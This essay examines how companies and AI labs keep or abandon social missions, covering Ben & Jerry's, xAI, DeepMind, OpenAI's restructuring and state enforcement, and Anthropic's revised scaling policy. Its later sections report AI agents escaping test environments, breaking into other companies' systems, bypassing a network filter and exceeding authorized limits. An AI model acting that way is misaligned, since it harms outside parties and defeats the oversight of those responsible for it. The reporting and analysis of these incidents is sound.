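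Etsy's decision is consistent with a listed company abandoning its social commitments, but converting to a benefit corporation was also difficult at the time. The rule preserved in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required approval from two thirds of all outstanding shares, so shares that weren't voted counted against conversion. No listed company had converted before, and Veeva did so only after lawmakers had lowered the threshold. Etsy also kept some of its social programmes and in 2019 began to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries. Losing the certificate removed an outside check on Etsy's conduct, but does not by itself show that its conduct got worse.

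### How xAI gave up its status

Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). The Decoder reported that the company chose Nevada's version of benefit corporation status and promised a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on that impact.

xAI published none and ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, MediaPost's summary of a CNBC investigation. The change attracted so little notice that Musk's lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation a year later. When a company loses a certificate, it disappears from a public list, but nobody outside xAI seems to have been watching for a Nevada filing.

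A month after the change, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. When CNBC investigated, the company had not installed the pollution controls it had promised. The timing is suggestive but does not show that the status had restrained xAI, because a benefit corporation's board could have approved the same turbines after weighing the pollution against the benefits of better AI. The missing reports are better evidence that the status meant little, since xAI ignored the duty to report while it still applied.

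xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which describes itself as a Texas corporation in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In May 2026, Musk wrote that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, according to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*. He was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes in SpaceX after its share sale, so any social commitment at the lab now depends largely on him.

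### Ben & Jerry's independent board

A company that sells itself has to persuade the buyer to accept its mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) calls this "an extraordinary concession".

The arrangement lasted about two decades without a lawsuit. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever arranged to sell the brand's rights there to an Israeli businessman, and Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale, according to Fortune (2022). The two sides settled, but the board sued again in 2024. It accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and later of forcing out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship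 and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

Under its merger agreement with Ben & Jerry's, Unilever "shall not" remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors ask for it in writing, according to a court filing, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. That month, the company introduced a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors. The limit counted past service and ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal.

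Three other Ben & Jerry's directors had until December 23 to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January six of the eight directors were gone and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever.

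Magnum also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which makes grants to other nonprofits, and the foundation joined the lawsuit. Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, quotes Magnum's reply that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and that it remained committed to funding the foundation. A term limit that removes the chair during a lawsuit looks more like a way around the ban on dismissals than ordinary governance, although term limits are common on corporate boards and a board that chooses its own successors may need some check.

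On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the claims against Unilever and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) explains that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf. The ruling on those claims therefore did not settle whether Unilever had kept its promises. But a company is unlikely to sue the owner that controls it.

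Some claims about corporate control and money survived. Within days, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation altogether, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen says the company appointed the directors improperly, but the company says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

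### DeepMind's conditions of sale

In 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise that it would not use their technology for military purposes or surveillance, and that it would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. Neither company published the agreement, so what is known about it comes from interviews and press reports. Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board, which reportedly met only once.

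DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like the ones nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In spring 2021, DeepMind's leaders told staff that Google had ended the talks.

Google had a reasonable case for refusing to give up control of DeepMind. It had paid for years of research that lost money, and in 2019 it wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Few owners would hand control to people who had paid nothing. That spending also left DeepMind with little bargaining power, because it could not have kept its researchers or computers without Google.

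The promise about military use became harder to apply as DeepMind's work went into products that Google sells to everyone. TIME reported that about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. The letter mentioned Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, which Google has said is not for sensitive military work. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, helped explain why Google was dropping its own public pledge on weapons. He may sincerely have changed his mind about what safety requires, but if he had not, he would have had to object to his employer's policy without an independent body to support him.

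### Why a buyer's promises weaken

A seller has the most power just before signing, when it can still refuse to sell. Afterwards the buyer pays the salaries, appoints the managers and can wait out a dispute. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had a contract, but Magnum controlled both the foundation's main source of money and Ben & Jerry's itself, the company in whose name the directors wanted to sue.

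Oliver Hart's earlier work on contracts helps explain the rest. No contract can cover every future event, so whoever owns the assets decides what it leaves open. The merger agreement restricted the dismissal of directors, but the owner rewrote the rules on who could serve. A ban on military use clearly covers a drone's targeting system, but it is less clear whether it covers a general model that an army uses to summarize documents.

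A promise is more likely to last if someone outside the company can enforce it and has money the buyer cannot cut off. For example, the buyer could place a large sum with an independent charity at the time of sale and lose it if a court found that the buyer had broken the promise. Sellers can ask for such terms only while they have an alternative, as DeepMind reportedly did in 2014, when Facebook was also interested in buying it.

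## Enforcement by attorneys general and courts

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can take a charity's directors to court if they abandon its purpose. Ben & Jerry's directors and DeepMind's founders had no outside body to enforce the promises made to them. The attorney general's power matters for OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its business. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were never charities, so no attorney general supervises their missions in this way.

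### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Suppose a museum sells a donated painting to pay for a restaurant. An American court would almost certainly refuse to hear a lawsuit from a regular visitor, even though the museum exists to serve people like her. Anyone can claim to be a visitor, so if visitors could sue, the museum would have to spend its money defending every unpopular decision in court. The donor usually can't sue either, unless he attached a condition to the gift, but a trustee who voted against the sale often can. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California let a minority of trustees sue after the majority decided to turn a college of osteopathy into a conventional medical school.

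If the trustees all agree, enforcement depends almost entirely on the attorney general, who acts for the public. In California, the attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. OpenAI is meant to benefit all of humanity, so hardly any of its beneficiaries could sue on their own.

The Foundation is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and both states supervise it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a state law that covers nonprofits from elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California.

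When charitable assets move into a business, the proceeds must go to the original charitable purpose or a similar one. An attorney general can demand an independent valuation, a full price, and approval by directors with no personal stake in the deal. If the charity refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to block the deal or remove the directors.

### The conversion of Blue Cross of California

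Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Its managers argued that they owed the public nothing, because the nonprofit still existed and owned the remaining shares. The state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, initially accepted this argument.

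Consumer groups and state legislators disagreed with the department, and it changed its position. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, assets worth roughly $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. Much of this was WellPoint stock, so the total depends on the share price used. Both foundations still make grants to improve health in California.

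The state preserved the money for charity, but WellPoint became an ordinary for-profit company, and the foundations had no continuing role in deciding whom it insured or what it charged. For a charity that mainly funds health care, $3 billion is a reasonable substitute for owning an insurer. Money is a poorer substitute for owning the company if the charity's mission is to make a dangerous technology safe, because the danger depends on what the company does.

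### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 agreement

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares, which would fund charitable work. Investors had put in $6.6 billion that autumn on the condition that the money would become debt if OpenAI did not convert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

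In April 2025, more than fifty organizations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop OpenAI's conversion until he had valued the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits (San Francisco Foundation, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). This was essentially the Blue Cross remedy, for assets the petitioners valued at over $300 billion. It would have had the same weakness, since the independent nonprofits would have had money but no say over OpenAI's models.

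In early May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. The reversal on nonprofit control is probably the best evidence that outside enforcement affected a lab's structure, and it happened without either state suing.

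The final agreement came in October 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. In return for the conditions below, Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, which also removed the profit cap.

| Subject | Condition in the California memorandum |
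|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Directors of the business may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the Foundation's board; it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director sit only on the Foundation's board |
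| Notice to the state | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the business, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California |
| Reports and meetings | A public report on the mission at least once a year; senior managers available to the state every quarter and Foundation directors twice a year |
| Support for the Foundation | Free access to the staff and technology it reasonably requests; the Foundation's board settles disagreements |

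The Delaware Department of Justice announced similar terms in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), including the two separate directors and advance notice of significant governance changes.

### What the conditions allow

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than Delaware's ordinary law on public benefit corporations. In the earlier example of a delayed release, OpenAI's directors could not weigh stockholders' losses from the delay.

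The rule bars directors from putting profit first, but they could still approve an early release if they believed it served the mission, perhaps because the revenue would pay for safety research or because the public needed time to adapt. To prove a breach, the state would have to show what the directors were thinking, and directors rarely put such a motive in writing.

After receiving notice of a proposed change, the state has three weeks to study it and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The state cannot veto the change, however, and would have to persuade a court to stop the Foundation. The Foundation's board can give up its controlling Class N stock, and the memorandum sets no fixed penalty for breaking the conditions. A dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

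The campaign group Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Compliance after one year

A year after the agreement, campaigners graded OpenAI in the *OpenAI Report Card*. They appear to be EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition had asked Bonta to reopen the deal in May 2026, so the report card comes from people who already thought the deal was inadequate.

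The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement on board membership but not its intent. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an expert on AI alignment, in September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. He sits only on the Foundation's board and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The campaigners suspect a public relations move, but OpenAI kept this promise, and its choice of an alignment expert went beyond what the memorandum required. Their objection to the board's overall balance is stronger, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Two of the nine joined both boards in July.

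The safety committee's record is harder to judge. In a review written just before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Kolter also said that its requests for more information had caused other delays and that nobody had pushed back. This testimony is the most direct evidence that the committee uses its power, but Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long, and some of the delays may have come before the 2025 agreement.

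Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, although its members are part-time directors. The memorandum requires the company to provide whatever the Foundation reasonably requests. The *OpenAI Report Card* instead states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, and treats the apparent lack of staff as a possible breach. If the Foundation never asked for staff, nobody breached the memorandum, but the Foundation would look like a rather passive overseer.

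The campaigners also complain that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement. The wording changed in a tax form covering 2024, according to Business Standard. The memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one on the tax form, so the new wording is not in itself a breach.

Their complaint about personal interests is closer to traditional charity law, which restricts deals that enrich a charity's own directors. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. ArcaMax reported that EyesOnOpenAI called the contract evidence of self-dealing and cited a section of California's corporations code that sets procedures for approving such transactions. The contract may have been good for OpenAI, and it is unclear whether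 that section applies to a Delaware charity whose subsidiary buys the chips. The state could find out who approved the contract and what they knew about their colleagues' shares.

After the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that the company "has been and will continue to be faithful" to its mission (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation of a serious security incident in July 2026. The company's first public report on the mission was due in late October. Not For Private Gain wanted that report to define what counts as a safety and security decision and to explain what the committee had known before the incident. Without those details, outsiders can confirm that the required directors exist but cannot tell whether the Foundation controls the most important decisions.

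### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He sued it in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case and sued again in federal court that August. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk also asked California for permission to sue as a relator, together with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) told the federal court in April 2025 that the attorney general had refused. In a letter, the state said that Musk had not shown how his case would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had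 offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. His lawyer replied that the state had misunderstood the bid, which would not apply if the nonprofit structure stayed in place.

Musk therefore had to rely on his position as a donor. He argued that he had given the money for charitable purposes. OpenAI replied that his gifts came without conditions and that he had once wanted a for-profit company himself. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the recapitalization. He also wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit a sum that Gold and Delouya put at more than $130 billion and CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put at $150 billion.

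On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The trust claim therefore could not rest on harm before August 2021, two years after OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Musk said he had understood the full change only in 2023.

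On the verdict form, the jury answered only the questions about time limits, The Decoder (2026) reported. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which they said had made the nonprofit enormously wealthy. But the nonprofit's wealth is little evidence of whether the company develops AI as the charity promised.

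Time limits on lawsuits are a particular obstacle when drift is gradual. Someone suing over the new subsidiary in 2019 could have shown little harm, but by the time the change was obvious, it might be too late to sue. California's attorney general has more time, because state law gives the office ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still reported only that he had vowed to appeal. At the time, xAI was pursuing an appeal there in a separate trade secrets case against OpenAI.

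### California's suit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and its business. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

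That comes close to accusing OpenAI of mission drift, but the legal claims don't depend on its mission. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. A public nuisance harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Local governments in California have successfully used nuisance law against lead paint makers, but applying it to AI training and testing is new. No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

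The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of any profits from unlawful practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation by both, they would total $5 billion. The court orders may matter more than the penalties, because anything the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

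OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published about the incident. If other labs have the same problem, the state could bring similar claims against them, because neither law requires the defendant to be a charity.

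At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged effects on children and vulnerable adults. In June, 42 attorneys general had also demanded documents about its business practices and their effect on users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).

### The limits of outside enforcement

Attorneys general had the most influence over OpenAI while it needed them not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, TechRider.ro reported, and a long court fight with California could have cost it some of that money. Now that the restructuring is complete, the state would have to prove a breach and might wait years for a judgment. OpenAI would have to notify the state of a sale of the company or a formal change to its mission, but not of a cut to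 its testing budget, which the state might learn of only at a quarterly meeting or after an accident.

Unfair competition law applies to every lab, but a claim of deception depends on what the company has told people. A lab could reduce its legal risk by making fewer promises about safety, which would leave the public with fewer commitments to hold it to. Nuisance law doesn't depend on a company's promises, but the state must show a threat to the public, and a gradual loss of caution may produce no visible threat for years.

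California also depends financially on the companies it supervises. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The first condition in the 2025 memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. The state's need for tax revenue gives it a reason to be lenient, although Bonta still sued.

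## Hiring, internal rules and self-imposed safety commitments

A lab's staff would learn of a cut to its testing budget long before a state attorney general did. Three studies of social enterprises examine how people inside an organization can keep it committed to two aims. AI labs have also tried to bind themselves with written promises about what they would do if their models, or a race with rivals, became dangerous.

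### Recruits without a past at two Bolivian lenders

*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared two Bolivian microlenders, Banco Solidario and Los Andes. Banco Solidario, which PRODEM had created, hired both former social workers and former bankers, and the two groups came into conflict. The social workers cared most about lending to poor entrepreneurs, and the bankers about repayment and interest.

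Los Andes hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them to pursue both social and financial aims. Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, adds that Los Andes's departments and staff incentives covered both aims together. The original study concluded that a hybrid organization needs a common identity, and that hiring and training are early ways to build one, though there is a limit to how much they can reduce the tension between the two aims.

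Two lenders can differ in many ways besides whom they hire, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The method may also make drift harder for employees to notice, because someone who learned the whole job from one employer has little to compare it with. If Los Andes had gradually moved to richer clients, each new group of graduates might have learned that this was normal.

### Separate jobs and regular arguments in France

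*Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana, Sengul and colleagues, 2015) studied French enterprises that hire long-term unemployed people, prepare them for ordinary jobs and sell what they produce. Using data from 2003 to 2007, it found that a founding team's early emphasis on the social mission directly improved social results, but was also associated with lower productivity, which made social results worse.

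Suppose, using made-up figures, that the founders' emphasis raises the share of workers who later find a job from 40% to 50%. If lower sales then leave less money for training, and this reduces the share by 4 points, it ends up at 46%. A sincere founding team can therefore still need people who worry about sales.

Case comparisons suggested that enterprises could manage this by giving social workers and production supervisors separate responsibilities and having them meet to discuss trade-offs, such as how many hours a worker should spend on the production line. Battilana reports that the enterprises that sustained high social and financial performance held such meetings, and that unresolved disputes over these trade-offs could paralyse an enterprise.

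### Objections at a Cambodian company

Digital Divide Data, founded in Cambodia in 2001, gave disadvantaged people data-entry jobs and helped pay for their education so they could move on to better work. *Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) traces the company's first ten years through 34 interviews, visits to board meetings and more than 3,000 documents. The company repeatedly favored either its social mission or its business until someone responsible for the other objected.

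In October 2004, a new board member with business experience read the accounts and warned that the company would run out of cash in less than three months. Its leaders then decided that needing help was not enough to qualify someone for a job. The following year they set separate business and social targets, and they asked a general manager to resign after he repeatedly put efficiency ahead of staff development. A 2008 review found that the business was covering its operating costs but had made little progress in spreading its model, so directors pushed it to reach more people.

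Smith and Besharov call the targets, specialist managers and outside partners behind these corrections "guardrails". They also stress that the leaders openly regarded the two aims as both contradictory and interdependent. This openness makes it easier for employees to object, whereas an employee at a lab whose leaders insist that commercial success always serves safety would first have to persuade them that a conflict exists.

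Smith and Besharov chose a company that had succeeded, and one of them was a friend of its founder. The company's history could also be read as mission drift. At first it sought the most disadvantaged people it could employ, but by 2005 its primary goal was a sustainable business that created opportunities for disadvantaged people. Smith and Besharov treat this change as a reinterpretation of the mission. Someone who held the company to its original plan might call it drift, although by 2010 more than 400 of its workers had moved on to better-paid jobs.

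### Who can object inside a lab

In France and Cambodia, the weaker aim was protected by people with enough standing that their colleagues had to answer them. Los Andes fits this pattern less well because it tried to avoid having rival groups at all. Its approach would work only if ordinary loan officers cared about both aims and felt able to speak up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant decisions to train or release models. The officer also reviews major contracts and monitors whether the safety work has enough resources. Employees can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports.

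But the officer is an employee and shares the final decision on most risk assessments with the chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it. In Cambodia, some of the most effective objections came from directors and funders whose careers did not depend on the company.

OpenAI's experience shows that a dedicated team can do little without that kind of support. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The French social workers were in a stronger position because public and nonprofit partners expected results from their half of the work. OpenAI's present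 safety committee, unlike the Superalignment team, can halt a release.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

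The clause addresses a real problem. If two labs are a few months apart, each has a reason to skip tests that would delay it enough for the other to get ahead. If the second lab stops competing, the first has time to run those tests.

OpenAI is not known to have acted on the promise and could easily avoid it, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI. Two labs that were nearly level might each expect to reach AGI first. The clause also fits badly with Altman's 2025 description of "many great AGI companies", which leaves no single project to assist. Investors would probably object to helping a competitor, although under the California agreement directors would have to ignore investors' financial interests if the choice counted as a safety decision.

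### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards for models that crossed them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

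Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that general commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. The company also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

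Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to put some of the highest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

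The old policy did have some effect. Anthropic says it led to better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that any model would comply, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything, and many expected Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

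The critics have a good point that a promise to pause when safeguards aren't ready matters most when those safeguards are very difficult to build. That difficulty is therefore a poor reason to drop the promise, and Anthropic's case rests on its other claim, that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe. That same month, the company was risking much of its business over two limits on military use, so an unwillingness to make sacrifices for its principles is too simple an explanation.

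### Why a promise that can be amended binds weakly

Let G be what a lab would gain by not keeping a promise. Breaking it openly would cost B in lost trust, departing staff and lawsuits, while amending it beforehand would cost A. A lab that cares only about these amounts keeps the promise if

G < the smaller of A and B

Suppose a six-month pause would cost a lab $10 billion, breaking its promise to pause would cost $15 billion and amending the promise would cost $3 billion. The lab would pause if its only alternative were to break the promise, but amending costs less than either, so it changes the text and continues. Pauses become more expensive as a company grows, so a lab that would have kept its promise in its early years may later amend it instead.

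At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can replace the directors it elects, but it cannot veto an amendment. Requiring the trust's consent would raise A considerably. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes, which at least makes quiet revisions harder. It had issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

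### When a promise should depend on rivals

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if two labs both continue and 2% if both pause. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. On that view, a lone pause might raise the risk to 12%. Each lab should then pause only if the other does, and a promise to do so could bring the risk down to 2%. But if a lone pause would slow the race or alarm governments into acting, it might lower the risk to 8%, and an unconditional promise to pause would be better. Much of the argument over version 3.0 is about how risky a lone pause would be, which nobody can measure.

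Anthropic kept some promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | As needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
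| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that costs no more to copy | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a close race in which one competitor is careless. This may be the most likely case, and the old policy would have required a pause in it too. Anthropic can now continue, but if its decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own added risk small, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This replaces a fixed rule with a chance for people outside management to object.

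A condition that covers every competitor is also hard to meet. If each of four rivals independently has a 70% chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all four do is 24%. Even if they all did, Anthropic would still need strong evidence of it.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it and OpenAI both paused some of their work. After its agents' break-in in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

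Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. It later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

By pausing, the labs risked falling behind, since a few weeks can matter in a close race, though they could keep selling their existing models while training stopped. But the pauses followed harm to outsiders, and a company that cared only about lawsuits would have had good reason to do the same, just as a chemical manufacturer shuts down a leaking plant whatever its mission.

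OpenAI's next pause is somewhat better evidence of caution. On September 20 an agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The chatbot incident seems to have done little damage, but the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and federal regulators were already investigating the industry.

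Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the public after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up the product before any customer could use it, and because the news came from a newspaper report, it is less likely that the company did it for show. But withholding the model also made commercial sense, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

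Concern for the mission, fear of liability and care for reputation were all reasons for restraint in these cases, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. A model that worked well for its customers but endangered other people would be a more revealing case. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary users comes closer, because some customers would have paid for them. But OpenAI could also have expected lawsuits if someone had misused these abilities.

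### Pacing the whole industry

In September 2026, two months after the employees' letter on the same subject, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

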